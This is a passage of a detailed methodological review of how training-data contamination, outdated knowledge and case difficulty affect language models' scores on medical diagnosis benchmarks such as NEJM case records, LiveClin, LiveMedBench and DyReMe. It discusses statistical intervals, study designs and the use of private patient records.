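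Sonnet's score fell by 8.8 points. Treating every run as independent gives an interval of −14 to −4 points, which seems to show a real decline. With ρ at 0.7, the interval is −28 to +10 points, which includes zero. Repeated runs make the estimate for each case more precise, but the study still has only 30 new cases.

Sonnet and Gemini 3 have the same stated cutoff, so they can be compared on identical groups of cases. On the 31 older cases, the four Sonnet configurations averaged 74 per cent and the four Gemini ones 76. On the 30 newer cases, Sonnet averaged 68 and Gemini 81. The newer cases cannot have been harder for every model, since Gemini scored higher on them than on the older ones. Sonnet may have recalled some of the older cases, or Gemini may have trained on material from after its stated cutoff. But the 13-point gap on the newer cases amounts to about four cases, so chance is also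 a reasonable explanation. The four Sonnet configurations are the same model tested on the same patients, so they do not count as four separate confirmations.

Sonnet's decline was larger, between 14 and 17 points, when the model also saw a misleading clinician's suggestions. Memorisation could explain this, since a model that has memorised the answer would be less likely to follow a clinician who has missed it. In its basic configuration, Sonnet lost nothing on the older cases when the misleading suggestions were added, but lost 7.5 points on the newer ones. Gemini 3 Flash with high reasoning showed nearly the same pattern, gaining 3.5 points on the older cases and losing 3.8 on the newer. Both models may have memorised the older cases, or the misleading suggestions may have been more persuasive for the newer ones.

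The comparison also provides little evidence about famous old cases. All 61 cases date from 2024 or later, so even the oldest had been in print for only about 17 months when Opus's training data ended, and for less than a year when GPT-5's did. Journalists, teachers and reviewers had had little time to retell them by then. The older cases used for Llama and o1-preview go back to 2021, so those comparisons would be better suited to detecting recall if they had more new cases.

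### Getting more from the cases available

Evaluators can reduce the uncertainty a little by adding older cases, which requires only computing time and grading. For the fall from 80 to 70 per cent, using 350 older cases would reduce the number of new cases needed from 290 to about 257. Even with unlimited older cases, evaluators would still need 165 new ones, or about four and a half years of CPCs. In the Llama study, replacing the 70 older cases with an infinite number would have narrowed the interval only from about 21 points on either side to 19.

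Cases from further back are also less comparable with new ones. Buckley and colleagues tested o3 on CPCs from 1923 to 2025 and found that its accuracy ranged from 74 per cent for the 1940s to 87 per cent for the 2000s and 2010s. All these decades are well before o3's cutoff, so the cutoff cannot explain the 13-point spread. Medicine and the editors' choice of cases both changed over the century. An evaluator who compared new cases with the full archive could easily mistake such a difference for memorisation, or miss memorisation because of it. Cases from the few years before the cutoff make a better comparison group.

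Pooling several models helps more if their cutoffs differ. Lopez and colleagues could measure the effect of a clinician's suggestions with only 61 cases because each case appeared both with and without them, so its difficulty cancelled out. A single model cannot offer the same pairing for publication dates, since each case is either old or new to it. But a case from March 2025 is new to Gemini 3 and old to Claude Opus 4.5. An evaluator can use this by fitting a model such as:

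log[pᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ)] = aᵢ + cⱼ + βxᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that model i solves case j, aᵢ is the model's general ability, cⱼ is how easy the case is, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the case appeared before the model's cutoff and 0 otherwise. A positive β means models do better on cases they could have trained on than their general ability and the difficulty of the cases would predict.

Pooling 17 configurations still does not give 17 times as many cases. In the study by Lopez and colleagues, 23 of the 61 cases were published before the training cutoffs of some configurations and after those of others, and only those 23 allow a comparison on the same patients. The single β is also an average across models. If one developer's model had memorised many CPCs and the others none, β could be close to zero, so a value near zero does not rule out memorisation in an individual model.

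Combining published studies has a similar limit. The results for Llama and o1-preview are not independent, because Brodeur and colleagues used all the diagnostic CPCs from the period, including the 70 older cases from the Llama study and probably its 22 newer ones. A weighted average that treats the results as independent gives a fall of about 3 points, with an interval of −16 to +10. The true interval is wider, because any peculiarity of the shared patients affects both results.

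Researchers who want to claim that memorisation has little effect can use an equivalence test. They choose a margin in advance, such as ten points, and conclude that the difference is smaller than that only if the data rule out a larger one. For memorisation, a one-sided version (a non-inferiority test) is enough, because the concern is that accuracy is lower on new cases. The researchers subtract accuracy on old cases from accuracy on new ones, calculate a 90 per cent interval for the difference, and check that its lower end is above −10 points. A small sample widens the interval, which makes the claim harder to support rather than easier.

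Neither NEJM comparison meets this standard, because the lower end is about −15 points for Llama and −20 for o1-preview. If a model's true accuracy were 80 per cent on both groups, a study would need about 198 cases in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of passing with a ten-point margin, and 792 with a five-point margin. The choice of margin should depend on how the score will be used. A ten-point margin may be acceptable when a model leads physicians by 50 points, but it is too wide to rank two models that are 3 points apart.

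Until enough new cases accumulate, the most useful change is to report the size of the difference and its uncertainty instead of "no significant difference". For o1-preview, a paper could report that accuracy was 6 percentage points lower on 34 newer cases than on 109 older ones, with a 95 per cent interval from 23 points lower to 10 points higher. Authors can also publish the result for each case and each run, with the case's publication date. Lopez and colleagues cannot redistribute NEJM's text, but they list the identifier of every case and share their code. If other groups did the same and added their results for each case, later researchers could combine new cases across studies without counting the same patient twice.

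## Regularly refreshed benchmarks and why scores fall on newer cases

A live benchmark is one whose makers regularly add new cases or replace old ones. If it draws on a larger source than NEJM, it can test each new model on hundreds of post-cutoff cases instead of about thirty. Two teams described live medical benchmarks in 2026, and both found that models tend to score lower on newer cases. This could be because the models memorised the older cases, because their medical knowledge is out of date, or because the newer cases happen to be harder.

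### How LiveClin turns case reports into questions

*LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) started with case reports that appeared in the open-access part of PubMed Central in the first half of 2025. GPT-4.1 sorted them into 72 groups of diseases, and the researchers sampled up to 30 reports from each group, 2,150 in total, so that common topics would not dominate.

OpenAI's o3 then turned each report into a short exam. One instance of the model wrote an opening scenario, limited to what the doctors knew when the patient arrived, and three to six multiple-choice questions with ten options each. Every question adds new findings, so the exam covers the patient's care from the first assessment to treatment and follow-up. In one example, a 30-year-old woman comes in with knee pain that turns out to be caused by a bone tumour. The last question is which drug to try after two treatments have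 failed.

A second instance of o3 critiqued the accuracy and difficulty of the questions, and the first instance rewrote them, for up to ten rounds. A third checked that each answer agreed with the report and that a reader without the report could work it out. This left 1,869 exams for physicians to check. One physician checked each exam against the same two criteria, and a second reviewed that physician's work. The 239 physicians spent about 1,770 hours and accepted 1,822 exams. The final benchmark has 6,605 questions on 1,407 cases, with at most 20 cases per disease group.

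The physicians rejected only 2.5 per cent of the exams they saw, so the automated steps had already removed most of the flawed ones. In a separate trial on 200 reports, reviewers passed 92.5 per cent of physician-written exams for accuracy, compared with 98.4 per cent of the o3 exams that had survived all three automated steps. The physicians' questions were also easier. Three weaker models all answered 38.5 per cent of them correctly, compared with 5.5 per cent of o3's.

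LiveClin counts a case as solved only if the model answers every question about it correctly. The average case has 4.7 questions, so a model with an independent 80 per cent chance of getting each one right would solve about 35 per cent of cases. The best of the 26 models, o3, solved 35.7 per cent, and GPT-5 solved 35.5 per cent. On a sample of 100 cases, both did slightly better than attending physicians but worse than chief physicians, the most senior group. Since o3 wrote and screened the questions, it may have had a small advantage.

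### A new set every six months

Wang and colleagues plan to replace the whole set every January and July with cases from the previous six months, and to retest existing models on the new set. They estimate that each update takes about 11 days and costs $53,500, or $38 per case at the current size. Quality checks, mainly the physicians' time, account for $45,000. Writing the questions costs $3,500 and running the models $5,000.

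The schedule relies on the delay between collecting a model's training data and releasing the model publicly. According to Wang and colleagues, this delay is about six to eight months, so a fresh set should be newer than the training data of models released at about the same time.

This protection weakens over each cycle. The first set covers January to June 2025. If a model were released at the end of June 2025, six months after its training cutoff, its training data would end in December 2024, before any of the cases. But a model released at the end of December 2025, just before the set is due for replacement, could have most of the cases in its training data if its cutoff were eight months earlier, at the end of April, and all of them if its cutoff were six months earlier, at the end of June. GPT-5.4 has an August 2025 cutoff, so all 1,407 cases predate it.

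### Weekly cases from online communities

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects cases every week from four online medical communities: iCliniq, where patients ask doctors questions; the Student Doctor Network, a North American forum; and DXY and Medlive, two Chinese platforms for health professionals. The benchmark has 2,756 cases from January 2023 to early 2026, 1,568 in English and 1,188 in Chinese. Each consists of a patient's story, a question and advice from at least one verified physician.

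Language models carry out nearly every step. One extracts the patient's details, the question and the advice from the discussion. Another checks that the question makes medical sense, compares the advice with guidelines and published research, and discards the case if the evidence contradicts any of the advice. The first model then checks that every detail comes from the original discussion, rewrites the case as continuous text, and turns the advice into about six marking criteria, which GPT-4.1 uses to grade the answers. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 38 models, with 39.2 per cent.

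Automation lets a small team maintain a benchmark with almost twice as many cases as LiveClin, but it lowers the quality somewhat. Two physicians checked a random sample of 50 cases and approved nearly all. But even if they had found only one flawed case, the true share could be as high as one in ten, or nearly 300 cases in the whole benchmark.

The answer key is a bigger weakness. It comes from online discussions, where the doctor giving advice may never have examined the patient, and the benchmark does not require anyone to report whether the advice was right. In a case report, a biopsy, an operation or the patient's later course has often confirmed the diagnosis. The benchmark's cases can also lack important details, because a case passes if the patient's story contains just over half of the details that the checking model classifies as necessary. Grading adds further noise, as the correlation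 between GPT-4.1's scores and the physicians' was 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

Patients usually post a question while they have the problem, so the forum cases are less likely than case reports to have an earlier public version that would make their dates misleading.

The supply of usable forum cases is also smaller than weekly collection suggests. The 2,756 cases in *LiveMedBench* come from three years of posts, an average of about 75 a month, while LiveClin has about 235 for each month it covers. The *LiveMedBench* project page still listed the paper's total in April 2026, though it may describe one of the fixed snapshots that Yan and colleagues publish to keep results comparable.

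### GPT-5's fall in the LiveClin pilot

Wang and colleagues ran a pilot study to measure how much the age of the cases affects scores. They drew random case reports from five half-years, from the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, and put them through the same automated steps, but left out the physicians' checks to save money. They kept 200 exams for each half-year. GPT-5 solved up to 45.0 per cent of the cases from before its cutoff, but nearly 10 percentage points fewer of those from after it. The researchers report the same pattern for the other models.

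If each figure comes from one set of 200 cases, GPT-5 solved 90 of the older cases and about 71 of the newer ones. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall then runs from about zero to 19 points, so the true fall could be negligible or twice as large as reported.

The 45.0 per cent is also GPT-5's highest score on the older cases, so using it as the baseline exaggerates the fall. Three of the five sets entirely predate the model's cutoff in the autumn of 2024. Even if GPT-5's true accuracy were the same on all three, the highest of the three scores would be about three points above it on average, by chance. Comparing the newer cases with all 600 older ones would avoid this exaggeration and narrow the interval.

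The lower score, GPT-5's 35.5 per cent on the full benchmark, is better supported because it comes from 1,407 cases, all published after the model's training cutoff, and agrees with the pilot result. However, the two samples are not strictly comparable because only the full benchmark balances the disease groups.

The scoring rule also makes the fall look larger. With 4.7 questions per case, and assuming errors are independent, a drop from 45 to 35.5 per cent of cases correct corresponds to a drop from about 84 to 80 per cent of individual questions correct. Leaving out the physicians probably made little difference, since they later rejected few exams.

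### Smaller falls on LiveMedBench

Yan and colleagues compared each model's score on the full benchmark with its score on the cases published after its training cutoff. The second score was lower for 32 of the 38 models. Kimi K2 had the largest fall, at 3.99 points.

The full benchmark also contains the post-cutoff cases, so this comparison understates the difference between old and new. Let F be the score on all cases, N the score on the post-cutoff cases, O the score on the older ones, and f the share of cases that are post-cutoff. Then F = fN + (1 − f)O, which gives:

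O − N = (F − N)/(1 − f)

Kimi K2's developer has not disclosed its cutoff, so Yan and colleagues used its release date, July 2025. If the cases are spread evenly over time, about 16 per cent are newer than that date, and the fall from older to newer cases is about 4.8 points instead of the reported 3.99. The correction is much larger for a model with an early cutoff, such as GPT-4o. About 73 per cent of the cases are newer than its cutoff of October 2023, so a reported fall of one point would mean a real fall of 3.7 points. The reported falls therefore cannot be used to rank models by how much they have memorised.

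Using a model's release date to separate old cases from new ones shrinks the reported difference further, because cases published between the model's true training cutoff and its release count as old even though the model could not have trained on them.

The fall in 32 of 38 models is weaker evidence than it would be if each model had answered its own random sample of cases, because the models share most of their post-cutoff cases. If the cases from late 2025 were slightly harder than average, nearly every model would score lower on them, including models that had memorised nothing.

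### Three explanations for a fall

Wang et al. and Yan et al. attribute the falls to both contamination and outdated knowledge, where a model fails a new case because the medical facts it needs appeared after training. Neither team measures how much each contributes. A third possible cause is a change in the cases themselves. The three explanations differ in when scores should fall and on which cases.

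| Explanation | When scores should fall | Which cases should cause the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Lost recall | At each model's own cutoff | All kinds, including cases that need no recent medical facts |
| Outdated knowledge | Gradually, as cases get further from the model's cutoff | Cases that depend on recent facts, such as a new drug or a revised guideline |
| Harder or different cases | At the same date for all models, whatever their cutoffs | Those of a type that has become more common in the newer set |

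**Lost recall.** If recall explained all of GPT-5's fall in the pilot, the simple formula for an inflated score implies that the model could recall about 15 per cent of the older cases. That would be a lot for this benchmark. GPT-5 cannot have memorised the questions, because they are new, and to solve a case it must choose the right tests and treatments as well as the final diagnosis. It would need to remember several details of each report, and most of the reports never had the publicity of the case of the athlete and the toothpick. Partial recall could still help, because a model that remembers the diagnosis can work out some of the other answers from it.

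**Outdated knowledge.** Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, studied how well models keep up with changing medical evidence. They took 16,501 questions from reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies and updates its conclusions. For each question, the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The conclusion had changed for 512 questions. In 2011, for example, reviewers found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may help a little.

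Six of the eight models matched the outdated conclusions better than the latest ones, by at most five points on the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that weights the three possible answers equally. Llama 3.3 did better on the latest conclusions, by 7.4 points. The models gave the outdated answer to between 32 and 41 per cent of the questions. Guessing among three answers would produce it about 33 per cent of the time, so these results are only modest evidence that models retain old conclusions.

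Average scores on the full set declined for newer reviews, and were lower in every year after 2016 than in any earlier year. Vladika and colleagues put the models' cutoffs at 2023, so the cutoff cannot explain a decline that began years before. They suggest that models score higher on older reviews because the findings have had more time to spread. The titles of older reviews appear more often than those of newer ones in OLMo 2's public training data.

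If the same is true of case reports, recall would also decline gradually for newer reports, because they have been retold less often. Researchers could then no longer tell from the timing of a fall in scores whether it came from lost recall or outdated knowledge. A comparison covering many years could also show a fall even if nothing changes at the cutoff.

**Harder or different cases.** LiveClin also has a private leaderboard with a small new set of cases each month, to catch developers who tune their models to the public set. All nine models on it scored 2.5 to 2.8 points lower on the August 2025 cases than on the July ones. That drop is more than half the size of the largest fall on LiveMedBench, even after the correction. A model can hardly become outdated in a month, and GPT-5, for one, could not have been trained on either set. The obvious explanation is that the August cases were harder.

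These monthly figures call for some caution because the changes are more uniform across models than they should be by chance. The researchers describe each set as having 140 items, so one case is worth 0.7 points, yet the scores of nine very different models all changed by nearly the same amount. Only two of the 18 reported percentages correspond to a whole number of cases out of 140. Averaging over repeated runs might explain the fractions, but not the uniformity.

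A higher share of rare diseases seems to make a set of cases only slightly harder here. Physicians classed 84 per cent of LiveClin's cases as rare. GPT-4o mini solved 14.2 per cent of the rare cases and 19.3 per cent of the others, so a set made up entirely of rare cases would lower its overall score by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 did about equally well on both kinds. Difficulty can also change in other ways. On LiveMedBench, for example, the balance between patients' and professionals' questions, or between English and Chinese, could shift from month to month.

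### What retrieval can separate

If models fail on new cases because they lack recent facts, giving them those facts should help. Yan and colleagues tested this by having six models answer cases from January 2026, first from memory and then with retrieval, in which a search system adds relevant medical texts to the prompt.

| Model | All cases, without retrieval | January 2026, without retrieval | January 2026, with retrieval |
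|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2% | 36.8% | 37.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.3% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| Baichuan M3 | 25.6% | 24.5% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.0% | 23.2% | 24.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5% | 16.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.5% | 8.7% | 15.5% |

On average, the models scored 3.7 points lower on the January cases than on the full benchmark, and retrieval recovered 2.7 of those points. Qwen3-14B regained everything it had lost, while GPT-5.2 regained only 0.3 of its 2.4 points. Yan and colleagues conclude that the failures come from gaps in knowledge rather than poor reasoning. They also treat lower scores on newer cases as confirmation of widespread contamination risks, but the two explanations cannot both fully account for the same lost points.

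The experiment has no matching test on older cases. Retrieval might raise scores by 2.7 points there too, in which case the gain would have nothing to do with the date. This is plausible because the benchmark's makers used a similar search of guidelines and research to decide which doctors' advice to accept, so a model with retrieval may see some of the same passages that supported the reference answer, whether the case is old or new.

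Retrieval could raise scores more on new cases than on old ones because the model's knowledge is outdated, because it memorised the old cases, or because the new cases are harder. A model that remembers the answer to an old case gains nothing from looking up the disease, but it has to work out the answer to a new case, so the extra reading helps. If retrieval does not help, outdated knowledge could still explain the lower scores, because the search may have missed the relevant text or the model may have ignored it.

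Outdated knowledge does not explain very well which models' scores fell most. If it were the cause, the models with the oldest training data should lose the most points on the same January 2026 cases. But GPT-OSS 120B, whose training data ends in mid-2024, lost 1.8 points, while GLM-4.5, released in August 2025, lost 6.3. That month probably contributed only about 75 cases, however, so differences of a few points between models may be due to chance.

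Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 classify the causes of failure in each of the six models' 100 lowest-scoring cases. Missing or outdated knowledge accounted for at most 17 of the 100 for any model, and for none of GLM-4.5's. The most common failure, in 35 to 48 cases per model, was ignoring details of the patient. The classification covers cases of all dates, so outdated knowledge could explain a larger share of failures among the newest. GPT-4.1 may also miss outdated advice because its own training data ends in mid-2024, although it was given the doctor's answer for comparison.

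Vladika and colleagues tested retrieval on their 512 questions with changed answers by adding the abstract of the first PubMed search result. The F1 scores of five models rose by 3 to 16 points, but the best still reached only 42. This gain is also hard to interpret, because the first result may often have been the Cochrane review that the question came from, in which case the model was given the answer rather than more up-to-date medical background.

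To learn more about why scores fall, evaluators could first let the model search only texts from before its cutoff, then add newer texts, leaving out the case report and anything that retells it. If scores fall because the model's knowledge is outdated, the newer texts should raise its scores further on new cases but not on old ones. If scores fall because the model hasn't memorised the new cases or because those cases are harder, the newer texts should not have this effect, unless they happen to describe very similar patients.

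### Comparing two models with different cutoffs

Evaluators can also remove much of the effect of difficulty by testing two models with different training cutoffs on the same cases. They need one group of cases published between the two cutoffs, which only the model with the later cutoff could have trained on, and another published after both, which neither could have trained on. For example, if one model's training data ends in June 2024 and the other's in June 2025, the first group would come from between those dates and the second from after June 2025.

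| | Cases from between the cutoffs | Cases from after both cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 60% | 55% |
| Later model | 72% | 61% |
| Later model's lead | 12 points | 6 points |

The later model's 11-point fall at its cutoff is not strong evidence of memorisation by itself, because the newer cases are probably harder. The earlier model could not have trained on either group, and it falls by 5 points on the same cases. The later model is also better in general, since it leads by 6 points on cases new to both models. Subtracting that lead from its 12-point lead on the other group leaves 6 points that neither difficulty nor general ability explains.

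If recall explains all of those 6 points, the later model would have scored 66 per cent without it. By the simple formula, the model could then recall the answers to about 18 per cent of the cases published between the cutoffs.

*Outdated knowledge can still produce the same result.* The later model's extra year of training data contains that year's new guidelines, drug approvals and reviews as well as its case reports. Suppose a tenth of the cases in each group depend on facts published in the same period as the case. Neither model knows these facts for the newest group. The later model has learned them for the group between the cutoffs, which raises its accuracy on that tenth by 60 percentage points. This adds 6 points to its lead across the whole group, the same amount left over in the example, even though the model has not memorised any cases.

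The subtraction removes some of this effect. A guideline from early 2025 is still useful for a patient in late 2025, so the later model has that advantage on the newest cases too, and the subtraction cancels it. It doesn't cancel the effect of facts that matter mainly for cases from their own period. Case reports may depend on such facts more than routine cases do, since Wang and colleagues note that these reports typically present unexpected findings and innovative treatments.

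Physicians could separate these two explanations by marking the cases that depend on anything published after the earlier model's cutoff. If the 6 points disappear when those cases are left out, outdated knowledge is the better explanation, and if they remain, recall is more likely. A case like the athlete's would be especially useful because no recent discovery would help a model diagnose it.

The comparison also assumes that, if the later model recalled nothing, its lead would be the same on both groups. That assumption may fail if one group is much harder. If the earlier model solves only 5 per cent of the harder cases, a better model might solve 8 per cent, and its lead would shrink for reasons unrelated to training dates. The two groups should therefore be about equally hard for the earlier model.

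*A systematic evaluation of in-context learning in large language models*, the antibody study, used half of this design. The researchers used data published in 2022 to test one version of GPT-4 with a training cutoff of September 2021 and two with a cutoff of December 2023. When the prompt included 32 solved examples, the later versions did no better than the earlier one, and in some comparisons did worse. With 16 examples, one later version differed significantly from the earlier one. The researchers concluded that contamination was unlikely to have influenced their results.

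But they had no data from after December 2023, so they could not measure the later versions' general ability at the task. If those versions were weaker at it, recall could have hidden the weakness. The two later versions also performed differently from each other despite having the same cutoff, so something other than the cutoff affects the scores.

The full comparison needs many cases because it combines the uncertainty of four scores. If the two invented models disagree on 30 per cent of cases, the 95 per cent interval around the 6 points would run from −19 to +31 with a year of CPCs (about 37 cases) in each group, and from +2 to +10 with two sets the size of LiveClin.

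LiveMedBench may already have enough cases to try this. Yan and colleagues list a cutoff of September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2. At the benchmark's average monthly rate, about 825 cases fall between those dates and about 375 fall after the later one, and both models have already answered them. The LiveClin team could do the same by running new models on retired sets as well as the current one. They already plan to retest older models on each new set, and running the models is a small part of the cost of an update.

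## Unpublished records and altered cases

Testing a model on cases published before and after its training cutoff requires many recent cases and a reliable date for each. Evaluators can avoid both requirements by using unpublished patient records, or by changing published cases so that a remembered answer no longer helps. Unpublished records are hard to obtain and share. Altered cases are easy to produce, but a lower score on them is hard to interpret.

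### CaBot on 72 referral letters

The Undiagnosed Diseases Network is a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health for patients whose illness remains unexplained after extensive testing. The patient's doctor or another health worker writes a letter summarising the patient's history. Buckley and colleagues obtained 84 of these letters, with identifying details removed, to test their diagnostic system CaBot, which they had also tested on recent published cases. Genetic counsellors excluded 12 letters that were too short or had no reference diagnosis. CaBot, running on GPT-5.4, wrote a differential diagnosis for each of the remaining 72, and a counsellor compared it with the network's conclusion.

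The network evaluated and diagnosed 26 of the patients itself. For the other 46, its staff only reviewed the medical records and suggested a diagnosis.

| CaBot's answer | 26 patients diagnosed after evaluation | 46 patients with a diagnosis suggested from records | All 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the right broad category of disease | 16 (62%) | 34 (74%) | 50 (69%) |
| Names the specific diagnosis or gene | 13 (50%) | 33 (72%) | 46 (64%) |

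According to the study's abstract, CaBot "identified the working diagnosis" in 69 per cent of cases, but that figure includes answers that had only the broad category right. CaBot named the specific diagnosis for 13 of the 26 evaluated patients and listed it first for 12.

Those 26 are the better test of accuracy. For the other 46, a "correct" answer only means that CaBot agreed with the network staff's hypothesis, which later tests might refute. The same details could have misled both. Agreement may also be higher because staff can suggest a diagnosis from records alone only when the records point fairly clearly to one. Or the 22-point gap may be due to chance, since its 95 per cent interval runs from −1 to +45 points.

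Buckley and colleagues also report results for 26 letters that did not mention the diagnosis. These are a different group from the 26 evaluated patients. CaBot identified the right category in 10 (38 per cent), named the specific diagnosis or gene in 8 (31 per cent), and put the correct diagnosis first in 6 (23 per cent). If these were the only such letters among the 72, the other 46 did mention the diagnosis, and CaBot named it for 38 of those (83 per cent).

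Doctors often write down the conditions they suspect, and a useful system should take these into account. But choosing from a doctor's list is much easier than thinking of the disease unaided, so the result for the letters without the diagnosis is the most relevant to unaided diagnosis. That result, 8 out of 26, is compatible with a true rate from about 17 to 50 per cent.

A patient whose letter is unpublished may also be described in a published article. Researchers who solve a rare case often write it up, sometimes naming the gene in the title. GPT-5.4 could have been trained on such an article, or CaBot could have found it among the 1.6 million abstracts it searches. Evaluators who use private records should check whether anyone has published a description of the same patients.

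### Sixty private scans and 1,933 public cases

A small private set can also help check a large public one. For *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs*, researchers in Munich tested 16 models on Eurorad's published radiology cases. They used Llama 3 70B to remove 2,894 of the 4,827 reports because their descriptions gave away the diagnosis, which left 1,933. An answer counted as correct if the model's first three diagnoses included the right one.

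The researchers then gave the models 60 brain MRI cases from their own hospital. Each case had a short history and a written description of the images, as in Eurorad. The reference diagnosis came from tissue examination or from at least two neuroradiologists who independently agreed, with the patient's later course taken into account.

| Model | 1,933 Eurorad cases | 60 private cases | Difference |
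|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.6% | 76.7% | −2.9 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.2% | 71.7% | −1.5 points |
| Llama 2 70B | 47.8% | 31.7% | −16.1 points |

The models ranked in largely the same order on both sets, which is some evidence that memorised cases did not determine the ranking. The scores are less informative. GPT-4o's private score has a margin of 15 points either way, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 12.

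Chance doesn't easily explain a fall as large as Llama 2's, though it is the most extreme result among many models. Memorisation seems an unlikely cause, because Llama 3 70B is the same size and, being newer, had more opportunity to train on Eurorad, yet its performance hardly fell.

The two sets differ in other ways that could affect the scores. The wording of the Eurorad reports may hint at the diagnosis, as it can in any published case. The private cases are all brain scans, while only 413 of the Eurorad cases (21 per cent) are from neuroradiology, so it would be fairer to compare the private scores with scores on those 413 alone. Two radiologists who read the private cases scored 75 and 83 per cent, so the set was not impossibly hard, but there are no comparable human scores for Eurorad.

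### What private cases cost

Hospitals generally have to keep identifiable patient data under their own control. As Nananukul and Kejriwal point out, clinical teams can therefore often use only models that run inside the institution. This makes the leading commercial models the hardest to test on private records. The models that teams can use tend to be small and open, and in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study the smaller model from each developer scored 8.7 points lower on average than the larger one. Removing names does not fully solve the privacy problem for rare diseases, because an unusual combination of findings can identify someone.

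A private case also becomes less private each time an evaluator sends it to an outside company. The Munich researchers ran fifteen open models on their own hardware, but testing GPT-4o meant sending the cases to outside servers. They had already described the 60 cases in an earlier study of GPT-4, so an OpenAI model had probably received them before. OpenAI may not have trained on them, and a contract can forbid it, but an outside evaluator cannot verify that a provider has kept to the terms. The cautious course is to treat a case as unseen only the first time it goes to a given company, and to record every model that has received it.

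Other researchers cannot check results on unpublished records either. Anyone with a subscription can read an NEJM case and dispute its diagnosis, but outsiders have no access to the referral letters or the Munich scans. Organisers can partly address this by keeping the cases in one place and inviting others to submit models, as CPC-Bench does. For a closed model, they would still have to send the cases to its developer.

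Finally, patients in the Undiagnosed Diseases Network may differ from those in published cases. They reach the network only after other doctors have failed to explain their illness, so it mostly doesn't see patients who are easier to diagnose. A model could therefore score lower on these patients than on CPCs even if it had memorised no CPCs.

### Rewording a case and changing its details

The simplest way to alter a public case is to reword it. Rewording should prevent verbatim recall, but a model that has learned to link the athlete with the toothpick can still answer if the new wording keeps those details. Changing the patient's age, sex or occupation removes more of these cues. But these changes can also alter the correct answer, since working in a mine, for example, makes some lung diseases much more likely.

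Research outside medicine suggests that the effect varies greatly between models. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), six models averaged 61.5 per cent on the original questions, 56.4 per cent on paraphrases and 54.5 per cent on versions that referred to things indirectly. GPT-4o's score on the indirect versions was almost unchanged, while Qwen3-235B lost 14.6 points.

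*MemoReason* (2026) replaced names and other specifics in documents and asked models questions about the text. All nine models did worse than on the original documents when the replacements changed the correct answer. When the answer stayed the same, the results ranged from a fall of 6.0 points to a rise of 1.5. This roughly fits the idea that models sometimes answer from memory, since a remembered answer would be wrong only if the correct answer had changed. But the new answers may also have been harder to work out.

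### Misleading patients in DyReMe

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?*, went further and added material intended to mislead the model. Their benchmark, DyReMe, turns existing diagnostic questions into messages that a patient might write. GPT-4.1 does the rewriting in four steps:

1. It looks up a disease that resembles the correct one. For pheochromocytoma, a hormone-producing tumour, this might be a different tumour of the adrenal gland.
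2. It uses that disease to build one of four traps: a mistaken self-diagnosis, a distracting medical history, irrelevant outside information or a misplaced symptom.
3. It rewrites the question in the style of a particular kind of person, such as someone with little medical knowledge. It copies only the person's way of speaking, because a detail such as occupation could be a clue.
4. It checks the result for logic, accurate symptoms and difficulty, and revises it until it passes.

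The researchers compared DyReMe with two earlier methods of rewriting questions. Self-Evolving reframes a question in six ways, and DyVal2 paraphrases it, adds irrelevant material and changes the order. The scores below are averages of top-1, top-3 and top-5 accuracy.

| Model | Original questions | Self-Evolving | DyVal2 | DyReMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.8% | 74.3% | 70.7% | 67.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.9% | 73.1% | 69.5% | 65.3% |
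| GPT-4o | 72.5% | 73.0% | 69.7% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 67.1% | 65.3% | 57.9% |

Zhang and colleagues present DyReMe partly as a remedy for contamination, and conclude that existing benchmarks overestimate what models can do. Their comparison gives little evidence that memorisation is the reason. Self-Evolving also changed the questions, yet ten of the eleven models scored slightly higher on its versions. If the models had depended on the exact wording, they should have scored lower. They may still have remembered which findings go with which diagnosis, which would still help them when a rewrite keeps the findings.

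Most of DyReMe's extra difficulty seems to come from the traps, because the benchmark became considerably easier when the researchers left out the misleading diagnoses. In one example, a patient with iron deficiency anaemia claims to have sideroblastic anaemia, a different disorder. GPT-4o gave the correct diagnosis, while WiNGPT2-9B, a medical model, accepted the patient's claim. Accepting a patient's mistaken diagnosis is a serious fault in a medical system, but a model can have this fault whether or not it has seen the case before.

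The traps might mislead doctors as well. Three experts rated the new questions almost as highly for quality as the originals (3.89 compared with 3.97 out of 5), but they were not asked to make the diagnoses. Without human scores on both versions, it is unclear how much of GPT-5's six-point fall comes from harder questions and how much from a weakness specific to the model.

### People and models on the same altered cases

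*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) did include people. It expanded 200 patient descriptions to 800 texts. For 100 of the originals, from a cancer dataset and an online health forum, Llama 3 8B swapped the patient's gender, removed it, or made the language more hesitant or more colourful. For the other 100, mostly exam questions and skin cases, GPT-4 wrote a conversation between a doctor and a patient and then summarised it.

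Four models and 36 medical students answered three yes-or-no questions about each text: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, referral or other resource. Three students read each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case, so none could rely on memory of another version.

The summaries changed the students' decisions much more than the models'. Students recommended home care over 30 per cent more often after reading a summary than after reading the original, and recommended tests and other resources about 20 per cent less often. GPT-4's summaries may have left out something important or made the patient sound less ill. A change that appears to affect only the format can therefore alter the decisions even of people who have not memorised the case.

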